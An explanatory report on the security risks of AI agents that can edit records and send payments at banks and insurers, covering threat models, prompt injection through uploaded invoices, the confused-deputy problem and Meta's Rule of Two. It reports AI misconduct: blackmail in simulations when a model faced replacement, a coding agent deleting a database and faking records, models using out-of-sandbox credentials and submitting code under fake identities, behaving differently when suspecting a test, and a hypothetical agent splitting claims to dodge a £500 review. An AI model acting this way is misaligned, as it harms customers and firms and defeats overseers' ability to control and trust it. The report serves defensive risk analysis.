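# Security risks of AI agents that can write to banking and insurance systems

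## AI agents and write access in banks and insurers

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out steps by calling software tools. The first language-model systems in banks and insurers mostly answered questions, summarised documents or drafted letters, and staff did the rest. Some firms now want to give agents write access, which is permission to make changes in a system, such as editing a customer's record, approving a claim or sending a payment. *The Mills Review*, a study from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems "empowered and trained to take them".

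Write access changes the security problem because an agent's mistake, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, can do harm without a person acting on it. For example, an agent may send a mistaken payment to a stranger's account before anyone has checked it.

A hypothetical insurer lets an agent settle household claims. The agent reads the documents a customer uploads, checks the policy and pays. It may pay up to £500 per claim and up to 60 claims an hour. On an ordinary day it settles about 400 claims averaging £200, so it pays out about £80,000. Over an eight-hour day that is about 50 claims an hour, fairly close to the cap.

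### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a customer of this insurer claims £180 for a carpet ruined by a leaking washing machine. The insurer's software gives the model a written goal (settle this claim under the policy terms) and a list of the tools it may use, with the inputs each tool needs. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a database itself. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to another program. The first tool call here might request the customer's policy by its number.

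An ordinary program around the model runs the request against the real system and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step from all the text so far. It might request the plumber's invoice, compare its date with the start of cover, and subtract the £50 that the customer must pay under the policy. The last tool call is "pay this claim, £130". The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on steps.

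Write access comes from the surrounding program and its login, so the same model can be harmless in one installation and able to move money in another. The insurer's instructions, the customer's invoice and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as text in one stream, which makes prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the agent reads) possible.

Older automation could also pay claims, but it followed steps that a programmer had set in advance and did the same thing with the same input every time. An AI agent works out its steps while it runs. The consultancy Deloitte lists three properties that distinguish agents from models that only respond to prompts: they determine their own approach to a goal; they connect to tools, data and other agents; and they operate with little or no supervision. A product can have one of these properties without the others, which causes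 much of the confusion about adoption.

### Four levels of permission

"Access to the claims system" can range from viewing a file to emptying an account, so it helps to sort permissions by how hard a mistake would be to undo.

| Level | What the agent can do | Typical job | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up records | Answering a customer's query | No record to repair, though disclosed information stays disclosed |
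| Propose | Prepare a change that somebody else must release | Drafting a refund | Discard the draft |
| Write reversibly | Change a record that staff can change back | Changing an address | Restore the earlier entry |
| Write irreversibly | Take a step the firm cannot reverse alone | Sending an instant payment | Ask the recipient or the recipient's bank to return the money |

The levels apply to individual tool calls, and one agent can usually make calls at several levels. The claims agent reads policies and invoices, writes its decision into the claim file, where a claims handler can still amend it, and then sends money. For security purposes, the agent's level is that of its payment call.

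A reversible write can also become irreversible with time. Staff can restore an old address in seconds, but if the bank has already posted a new card to the wrong one, the correction does not bring the card back. A payment order waiting in tonight's batch is reversible until the batch leaves, while the same order sent through an instant scheme reaches the other bank within seconds. Classifying a job therefore requires knowing what the change will trigger and how soon.

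### The systems and the controls around them

A bank's core ledger is its master record of accounts. Every deposit, withdrawal and fee is an entry, and an account's balance is the sum of its entries. Staff correct a mistake by posting an opposite entry, so the original stays on record. The payment system sends payment orders to other banks. A bank can usually correct a wrong ledger entry between two accounts at the same bank without outside help, but once the payment system has delivered the money elsewhere, the bank depends on others to get it back.

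Insurers keep a policy administration system, which records who has cover, for what, from which date and on what terms. The claims system holds a file for each claim, with the documents, the sum the insurer has set aside, the decision and the payments. The two systems exchange data, and both send data to the payment system. If somebody wrongly changes the bank details on a policy in March, the insurer pays a valid claim in June to the wrong person.

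Financial firms have long assumed that some employees will steal, many more will make mistakes, and software will sometimes fail. They already have controls for these risks.

Transaction limits cap what one person or program may do in a single payment or in a day. A junior claims handler might settle small claims alone but have to pass larger ones to someone senior, and the system refuses or holds anything above the limit. The claims agent's £500 and 60-an-hour caps are the same kind of limit.

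Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both start and approve a sensitive action. For example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it, and an employee who can add a supplier's bank details cannot also pay that supplier. Firms also apply the rule to software, typically by preventing the programmer who wrote a change from installing it on the live system. The insurer has set up the claims agent to both decide and pay claims within its £500 limit, whereas a stricter arrangement would split those two jobs.

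Reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as the bank's own ledger and the payment scheme's statement of what moved. It catches payments that went out twice or never arrived, but only after the event, often at the end of the day. It does not catch a payment that was recorded correctly but should never have been made. If the claims agent pays a fraudulent claim for £400, the claims file and the bank statement both show £400, so reconciliation finds no discrepancy.

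Audit logs record what each login did and when, and the people using the system should not be able to alter them. Investigators use them to reconstruct events and work out what to reverse. A log can show that the claims agent's login paid £130 at 10.42, but it won't show why unless the firm also stores the documents and tool results that the model received.

### How far firms have gone

The best public evidence on adoption comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the 196 responding firms completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

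The share of firms using agents falls quickly as the agents get more permission to act. 80% used agents to support decisions, by reading and proposing. 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. For the uses closest to irreversible writing (executing trades, initiating payments, approving customer outcomes), the share was at most 9%, including firms that only planned to start in the coming year.

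The 46% figure is hard to interpret. An agent that acts within predefined rules has write access to something, and the claims agent with its two caps would belong in this group. But the most widely deployed types were office-productivity and coding agents, so many of those actions may be edits to program code or internal documents rather than to customer accounts. The 9% figure is a better guide to how many firms let agents handle money, and it is an upper limit.

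The results also need care because the sample is small and the firms described themselves, as 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) notes in a Chinese summary of the results and of *Financial Times* reporting. It reports that only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy from outside suppliers, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, which bears on how well firms can describe their own systems. It adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

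Other surveys have found far more use of autonomous agents. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, against 2% in the British survey. The two surveys probably define "autonomy" differently, since different samples could not plausibly explain so large a gap. If the Alliance's definition covers any agent that acts within set rules, the comparable British figure is at least 46% and the two surveys are not far apart. If it covers only agents that act with little human involvement, the large gap remains.

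Alexander and Xiao warn in *An agentic bank?* (2026) that the word "agentic" also has no clear definition and that readers should treat claims of adoption sceptically. Respondents to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) included 352 financial firms, and 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among younger technology-based firms (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). Four of the five most common uses of AI of any kind were back-office functions, such as process automation and software engineering. These figures don't distinguish agents that can write to a ledger from agents that sort email.

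Surveys paid for by vendors call for further caution, because the vendors sell to the firms they describe. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* cites a survey commissioned by SoundHound AI, a voice-software company, in which 70% of banking leaders expected agentic AI to have a significant or game-changing impact, while 18% said their bank was actively deploying it and 33% were testing it in pilots. Insurance Post's *Agentic AI vision fails to match reality for two-thirds of insurance firms* reports a survey by the automation company Camunda, in which 69% of organisations said they used AI agents but only 11% of agentic use cases had reached production. Camunda sells tools for getting agents into production, so it has reason to report such a gap. Still, both surveys show far more talk and testing than live use, which agrees with the regulators' findings.

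In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave a similar account in May 2026. According to the summary in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), banks were taking a "measured approach" and using agents mainly for productivity and customer experience, though they might consider extending them to "material financial decisions". The banks that Deloitte names fit this description. Wells Fargo was developing custom agents with Google, and PNC was using agents to speed up work on its mobile app. Deloitte does not say that either bank let an agent change customers' accounts.

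Banks' plans for agents go further than their current deployments. In *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters that they were working with the FCA as they prepared trials with retail customers. The article lists moving idle cash into accounts that pay more interest as one use for such agents. This requires write access to a customer's money, and if the new account is at another bank, the transfer belongs to the irreversible level.

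European insurers were at an earlier stage. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that most of those using generative AI were still at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 84 of 957 use cases involved agents, mainly in early development, with 49 facing customers and 35 in the back office. The examples already in production were chatbots that give information about claims and systems that summarise customers' calls. On the four levels, these systems read data or at most add a note to a file. The lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026) wrote in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* that using agents outside closely controlled situations would be "a very bold choice" compared with the rest of the market.

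The real system most like the invented claims agent is Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that together finish their work in under five minutes. One plans the work, one watches data security, and the others check the customer's cover, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud, work out the payout and write a summary for a member of staff, who then makes the payment decision. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," an Allianz executive says there. Nemo is in production, and its agents do nearly everything the invented agent does, but they stop at the propose level on the payout, which is the most important decision.

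A second Allianz page, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, describes the same Australian system but mentions staff review only for potential rejections, so it is unclear what happens to a claim that the agents would approve. It also reports that Allianz handled 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Software extracts the text from an invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy, and uncertain cases go to a person. The automatically handled claims are paid without a human decision, but Allianz does not call this system an agent and describes it as a fixed sequence of checks. Insurers already let software pay small claims and let agents investigate them, and the invented insurer combines the two.

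## How write access changes the threat model

A threat model describes what a firm wants to protect, from whom, and by which routes harm could come. The insurer that runs the claims agent wants to protect its money, its customers' private data, the accuracy of its records and its ability to pay valid claims promptly. Possible attackers include a claimant with a forged invoice, a thief who has taken over a customer's online account, and a dishonest member of staff. The agent can also do harm without an attacker, by making a mistake or choosing a bad way to finish its task, which is why some specialists compare agents with employees. The routes are the documents customers upload, the results of tool calls, anything the agent keeps from earlier tasks, its login, and the software the insurer buys from others to run it.

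OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, recommends tracing the path from a low-trust input to an action with serious consequences, and then finding what limits that action independently of the model. The claims agent has a short path from invoice to payment. The two caps limit the size and number of payments, but nothing outside the model checks whether the insurer owes the money.

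### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort harm into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when somebody sees data they should not, integrity when somebody or something changes data without authority, and availability when people cannot use a system they need. Suppose the insurer had given its agent read-only access and used it to answer customers' questions about their claims.

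An AI agent that can only read an insurer's records could already seriously breach confidentiality. It might tell one customer about another's burglary claim, and as OpenAI points out, a firm cannot always undo a disclosure. Write access adds a few more ways for data to leak, such as an agent putting a private detail in the reference text of a payment, but most of this risk exists without it.

Write access affects integrity far more. A read-only agent might wrongly tell a customer that the policy covers a ruined carpet. This could cause a dispute, but the policy record is still correct and a claims handler can check it. An agent with write access that makes the same mistake records its approval in the claim file, where the handler would have looked. The payment system then sends the money because the file contains an approval, and it has no independent information about the carpet. The effects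 can continue for months. The customer's next premium may reflect the claim, and a fraud check that counts past payments may rate an invented plumber as an established supplier, which makes the next false claim more convincing.

*Agentic Security*, by Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads work on agents at the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, gives an example of the same pattern from outside finance. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents accept its alert as fact and shut down parts of the network. The original error is small, and nearly all the damage comes from the agents that act on it.

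Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such chains systematically in *SoK*. They divided a financial agent into layers, such as reasoning, tools, custody of money and settlement. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a failure in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing its defences, and they identified 12 routes. They also argue that research on language-model security often treats finance like any other use, although many financial transactions are irreversible. Their evidence comes mainly from blockchain payments and online services that agents pay for directly. They exclude traditional payment systems and call some of the routes speculative. The paper is therefore better evidence that failures can spread in this way than that they are likely to at an insurer.

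Write access also increases the risk to availability. If the read-only agent fails, staff can look up the files themselves, but an agent with write access can damage those files. Sotiropoulos cites the software company Replit, whose coding agent deleted a live database and then gave misleading answers about it. The claims agent has no tool for deleting records, but it can still delay payments to customers. It pays about 50 claims an hour and is allowed to pay at most 60, so anyone who gets more than ten small false claims an hour past it also delays genuine ones.

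### The confused deputy

Long before language models, programmers used the term "confused deputy" for software that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which customers could not change.

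UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a compiler that overwrote billing records after a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging notes. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, which it did. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the system, but nothing tied each request to the right one.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them. For example, if text in an uploaded invoice leads a claims agent to approve the claim, the claimant has in effect used the agent's permission to approve claims, which the claimant does not have.

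Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the compiler use only the customer's permissions when it writes the customer's file. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that any such repair exists for language models. He calls them "inherently confusable" because they enforce no firm boundary between instructions and data. A firm should therefore assume that an attack could, at worst, give the attacker the equivalent of direct access to the agent's tools. For the insurer, the worst case would be equivalent to letting every claimant use the payment screen, with a £500 limit.

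David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would mean that once the claims agent has read the invoice, it could do only what the claimant may do, such as submit or withdraw a claim, and could not approve anything. This would protect the insurer well but remove the reason for having the agent.

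On 1 May, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand announced joint advice on adopting AI agents. According to TechInformed, the advice includes a confused-deputy scenario, and the agencies warn that an agent with too many permissions can make a single compromise much worse.

### Why a valid login makes a bad payment look normal

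Suppose a manipulated claims agent pays £450 on a false claim. The agent uses its own login, has permission to approve and pay claims, and keeps the payment under the limit. Reconciliation finds no discrepancy, and the audit log shows the usual login on the usual server during working hours. The payment is also too small to stand out, at a little over half a percent of the £80,000 the agent pays out on an ordinary day.

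If a thief had stolen an employee's password instead, security staff could look for an unfamiliar device or a 3 a.m. login. A confused deputy attack leaves no such signs because the attacker never logs in to the claims system. Separation of duties would have required a second decision before the false claim was paid, but the insurer had dropped that requirement for claims under £500.

The same difficulty arises without an attacker. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. Its permissions may cover the supplier and the amount, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have checked with a manager, and software with fixed rules would have stopped because no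 rule covered the case. Access controls can check whether a login may pay this supplier, but they were not designed to check whether this payment was part of the agent's task.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Checking permissions for each action is not enough, so some security specialists look at the combination of abilities an agent has. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into collecting the private data and sending it out.

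The claims agent has all three abilities. It reads policies, addresses and bank details. It also reads documents from claimants, who stand to gain from what the documents contain. Finally, it can send information out in any message it writes to a claimant, and perhaps in payment references. The insurer could fairly easily prevent this by sending only standard letters and using the claim number as the payment reference. That would make it hard for an attacker to extract data, but the attacker could still use the agent to steal money.

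Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session, meaning a stretch of work in which the model keeps the same text in its input:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state (that is, it alters something in a system) or communicates externally.

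Under Meta's rule, a person or some other reliable check should approve the actions of an agent that needs all three. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it also covers changes of state, whereas the trifecta covers only data theft.

The claims agent also has all three of these properties, so the insurer would have to remove one. It could remove untrustworthy inputs by accepting invoices only from approved repairers, or by selling cover that pays a fixed sum when an official source reports a flight delay. This works for narrow products, but an ordinary household claim begins with the claimant's own account, and the insurer has no trusted source to confirm details such as whether a carpet got wet.

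Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that can move customers' money always has the last two, because the payment system is itself sensitive and a payment changes its state. Such an agent can't give up sensitive access the way Meta's example does, a research assistant that browses the web without the user's private data. It can follow the rule only if it reads nothing that a stranger could have written, or if something other than the agent approves its payments.

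The remaining option is to restrict state changes. The insurer could let the agent prepare payments for staff to release, as Allianz does with payouts in Project Nemo. Meta also accepts a looser arrangement, in which an email agent may write to trusted recipients without approval. The insurer could allow automatic payments only to the bank account already on the policy. This would prevent an outsider from diverting money to a new account, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest policyholder, who would be both the attacker and the trusted recipient.

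Because the rule applies to each session, the insurer might also split the job between two models. One would read the invoice without access to payments and pass on only a date and an amount. The other, in a fresh session, would receive those two values and make the payment. A date and an amount leave almost no room for a hidden instruction, but the amount could still be false, so the insurer would still need its ordinary fraud checks. Whether the arrangement complies depends on whether an amount from an untrusted invoice still counts as an untrustworthy input, and Meta leaves such details open.

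Even a customer-service chatbot can break the rule, because it reads whatever the customer types, looks up private data and replies. It is reasonably safe if it can access only that customer's records, because it then has no one else's data to disclose. The useful financial agents that can follow the rule are mostly those that read, propose actions, or pay on the basis of trusted data. An agent that reads strangers' documents and pays without further approval breaks the rule, however carefully the firm words its instructions.

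The rule also has a gap, which Willison pointed out in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta treats combining untrustworthy inputs with state changes as safe if the agent has no access to private data or sensitive systems. An agent that opens claim files from a public web form might have no access to existing records, yet an attacker could make it open thousands of false files for staff to clear. Meta warns that following the rule is not enough to protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve actions blindly. It supports the rule with worked examples but reports no tests of how many attacks the rule prevents.

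### Two expert lists of risks

*Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), published by the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), lists six risks specific to finance. The risks come from workshops that security specialists from European banks and insurers held between late 2025 and early 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten entries and covers agents in every industry. The table gives the EFR's illustrations and the OWASP entries closest to each risk.

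| EFR risk | Bank illustration | Insurance illustration | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of tools and gaining extra privileges | An attacker manipulates a customer-service agent with a refund tool into sending a large transfer to an outside account | A claims agent looks up medical records unrelated to the claim | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hidden instructions in an invoice tell the agent to delete audit logs | A competitor hides text on a website and distorts a market-analysis agent's report | Agent goal hijack |
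| Weaknesses in suppliers' software | A flaw in an open-source memory library exposes other customers' sessions | A compromised identity-checking agent lets through invented people, who make false claims | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Loss of human oversight and gradual growth in autonomy | A wealth agent buys volatile assets that breach the client's risk limits | A pricing agent finds stand-ins for protected characteristics and discriminates | Rogue agents; human-agent trust exploitation |
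| Feedback loops through stored memory | A fraud or credit agent measures new cases against its own past rejections | An underwriting agent reuses old reasoning and gives less weight to new evidence | Memory and context poisoning |
| Market instability | Similar trading agents at several firms all sell after a small shock | Reinsurance agents rely on a faulty model, and cover disappears across the industry | Cascading failures |

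The two lists don't fully match. Two OWASP entries have no counterpart among the EFR's six: unexpected code execution, where an agent runs harmful code, and insecure communication between agents. The EFR also includes market-wide crashes and unfair treatment of customers, which OWASP's entries barely cover. The lists probably differ because the EFR addresses boards and senior managers, while OWASP writes largely for people who build and defend software.

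In the refund illustration, the agent is a confused deputy because an attacker who isn't allowed to use the refund tool gets the agent to send the money using its own permission. Of the table's twelve illustrations, five clearly need write access (the transfer, the deleted logs, the volatile portfolio, the trading crash and the withdrawn reinsurance). Three need only an agent that reads and reports (the medical records, the distorted market analysis and the exposed customer sessions). The other four depend on whether the agent's decision takes effect before a person has looked at it.

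Keeping an agent at the propose level does not remove the risk of a wrong payment. As an example of human-agent trust exploitation, Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then reports a supplier payment as safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements, and a finance employee with write access relies on the report and approves the fraudulent payment.

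Both lists record expert judgement. The EFR paper says the likelihood and impact of these risks are hard to assess at this stage. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) drew on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies for its agentic list, which a board of outside experts then reviewed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named incident or demonstration to six of the ten entries. These examples prove that a failure is possible but not that it is common, so a bank should not read the order of the entries as a ranking by frequency.

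OWASP compared expert opinion with incident data for a different list, which covers language model applications in general. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the latest edition draws on thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which backs the project, said that expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

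Prompt injection kept first place on that list for a different reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. For a bank about to give an agent write access, the incident data so far are better evidence that excessive permissions are a concern than of how often attackers will exploit those permissions.

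### The public record of losses

Neither list ties a loss at a regulated bank or insurer to changes made by the firm's own AI agent. The incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues name involve general office assistants, coding tools and experimental agents, and none happened at a bank or insurer. The EFR's illustrations give no firm, date or sum of money. The EFR's contributors work in security at large banks and insurers, so they may know of cases they could not publish, but nothing in the paper indicates that they do.

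These lists include no financial case, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The OWASP list dates from December 2025, and firms have continued to deploy agents since then. There may also have been few opportunities for such a loss. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, at most 9% of firms were using agents for tasks such as starting payments, or planning to within a year.

A loss could also occur without becoming public, or without the firm recognising its cause. An insurer that discovers the false £450 payment will probably record it as claims fraud, because the log shows a valid login and the file contains an approval. Unless the insurer has kept the text the model received, its investigators may not be able to tell whether a hidden instruction caused the payment or the agent accepted a forged invoice as genuine. If they do find an instruction, the insurer has little commercial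 reason to publicise it, and publishing the details could help other attackers. A very large loss would be harder to keep private, but small ones could be counted as ordinary fraud for years.

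## The agent as a digital insider

In security work, an insider is someone who does harm with access that the firm gave them. An AI claims agent that pays a false claim through its own valid login fits this description. McKinsey's October 2025 playbook, *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, suggests thinking of AI agents as "digital insiders", meaning "entities that operate within systems with varying levels of privilege and authority". Like human insiders, they can do harm unintentionally or after an attacker has compromised them.

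This definition depends on access, not character. Taken literally, it covers even an old program that posts premium refunds overnight, since that program also has a login and privileges. Comparing an agent to an employee is useful only because the agent, unlike that program, works out its own steps.

Other writers use similar words more narrowly. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some agents may become "double agents", which suggests agents that end up working for somebody else. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent whose training has given it a slightly wrong goal, with no outside attacker involved. McKinsey's wider sense suits a bank better, because a bank usually discovers a wrong payment before it knows the cause.

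McKinsey also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations had encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, including improper data exposure and unauthorised system access. The figure is a poor guide to losses because a firm could be counted for a single minor incident, such as an agent opening the wrong folder.

### Error, forbidden means and manipulation

A digital insider can do harm in three ways: it can make a mistake, choose a forbidden method of reaching the goal the firm gave it, or be manipulated by an outsider.

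An agent can cause a loss by mistake. Suppose a claims agent misreads a poorly scanned plumber's invoice for £48.00 as £480. It subtracts the customer's £50 share and pays £430, although the insurer owed nothing. In a lending example from McKinsey, an agent that processes credit data counts an applicant's short-term debt as income, and the scoring and approval agents that rely on its output then grant a risky loan.

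It is harder to notice when an agent pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means. Suppose the insurer lets its agent open claim files, and tells it to settle claims within a day and pass any above £500 to staff. On a Friday evening, with no staff at work, a customer is owed £900 for a ruined kitchen floor. The agent opens two claims of £450 and pays both to meet the deadline. The customer has the right amount of money and won't complain, so the agent could go on splitting claims for months, until a fraudster notices that large claims are paid without a check. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns banks that this kind of unexpected action in pursuit of an assigned goal may be difficult to spot in real time and that its effects can compound.

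Manipulating an agent requires an outside party. For example, a claimant might hide a sentence in an invoice, and the model might treat it as an instruction to approve a false claim for £450.

All three cases look alike in the audit log, but they need different remedies. A second reading of the amount would catch the misread invoice, and a rule that adds up each customer's claims would catch the split claim. Neither check would stop the hidden instruction, because £450 is a plausible sum and the claimant has made only one claim.

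Real incidents don't always fit a single category. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the program. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the agent then generated fake data, including 4,000 users who did not exist, "to cover its tracks". No outsider was involved. The deletion may have been a mistake, a disregarded instruction or both, and the false records don't establish why the agent produced them.

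### Evidence that agents choose forbidden means

Language models are known to make mistakes, and researchers have manipulated them many times. The idea that an agent would knowingly break a rule to reach its goal used to seem more speculative.

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) had 16 models from several developers each handle a fictional company's email without supervision. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict over goals, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. The researchers had deliberately ruled out milder options, and they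 knew of no such case in real use. Developers have since replaced these models several times.

Later tests came closer to a bank's concerns by measuring whether a model uses a login that nobody gave it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for models working in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox so that a model could reach beyond it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials (such as passwords and access keys) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

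The fall from 39% to 3.1% within one line of models suggests that developers can reduce the tendency. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the 2025 simulations, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Some of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 could therefore come from better recognition of tests, and the sandbox figures can't separate this from a real reduction in the tendency.

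Mythos 5 had already affected people outside a test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated the model in July 2026. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and that Anthropic called its behaviour severe. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) adds that the model tried to persuade real developers to approve the code.

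*Frontier AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out and probed other organisations' systems over the internet. It adds that some commentators suspected the stories were a stunt to advertise the models' power. Developers do gain from seeming to have powerful models, but that explanation is less convincing for the July evaluation, which a government body ran.

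### Which controls on employees carry over

Banks have decades of experience with human insiders, and some of their methods work better on agents than on people.

A bank can learn more from testing a model than from vetting a person, because it can run the same claim through the model a thousand times and apply the result to every copy. However, the result is no longer valid once the supplier updates the model or the bank gives it a new tool. The *Systematic Survey* argues that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. This follows from its definition of the threat, which includes only agents that behave correctly in evaluation and diverge later, so it isn't evidence of how common such agents are. Tests can still provide useful evidence, including Mythos 5's 39% result.

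Training is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A bank can put its rules into every copy's instructions in a minute, but instructions don't constrain a model as reliably as a transaction limit constrains a payment program. In the 2025 simulations, explicit instructions against the harmful behaviour only cut one rate of blackmail from 96% to 37%. A bank that buys its model also can't easily retrain it, and may have to wait for the supplier to fix a fault.

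Checks on motive mostly fail with agents, because banks watch for employees with debts, grudges or unexplained wealth, and an agent has none of these. Its closest thing to a motive is its assigned goal, which is at least written down. A bank can therefore ask what an agent might do to meet a goal such as "settle every claim within a day" when a claim arrives on a Friday evening.

Deterrence also fails, because it depends on motive. An agent has no salary to lose and can't go to prison. In the blackmail scenario, the plan to replace the agent helped provoke the harmful behaviour, whereas the threat of dismissal should discourage an employee from misconduct. That scenario was built to produce conflict, so it would be unwise to conclude much from it about agents in general, but a bank clearly can't rely on threats to control an agent.

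The behavioural monitoring used for employees also suits agents fairly well. An agent's work is easier to measure than an employee's, and the bank can keep a much fuller record of it. McKinsey recommends recording prompts, decisions, intermediate reasoning and outputs as well as actions. However, an update can change the normal behaviour of every copy of an agent overnight, and a manipulated payment may look like any other.

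When a bank suspends a dishonest employee, colleagues take over the work. Suspending one copy of the claims agent, however, leaves the same fault in the other copies, and suspending them all stops about 400 claims a day. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a specialist, Meghji, who warns that taking an agent offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident. But a bank can correct the fault in every copy with one repair, which it cannot do with its staff.

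Separation of duties works for AI agents only if the second party is likely to fail differently from the first. Suppose one copy of a model decides a claim and another copy, with a different login, releases the payment. An invoice that misleads the first copy will probably mislead the second. The copies can fail together without any contact, whereas two dishonest employees would have to find and trust each other. Products with different names can also share a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A bank that used one to check the other would therefore gain little independence.

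NHIMG's *AI risk in banking is exposing gaps in legacy governance*, from a website about machine identities, argues that shared accounts and keys let agents take actions that no individual is accountable for, which undermines the separation of duties that banks rely on for their audits. A rule-based program, a person or a model from another developer would be a better second party, though models from different developers can still make the same mistake.

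### Cheating that spreads between agents

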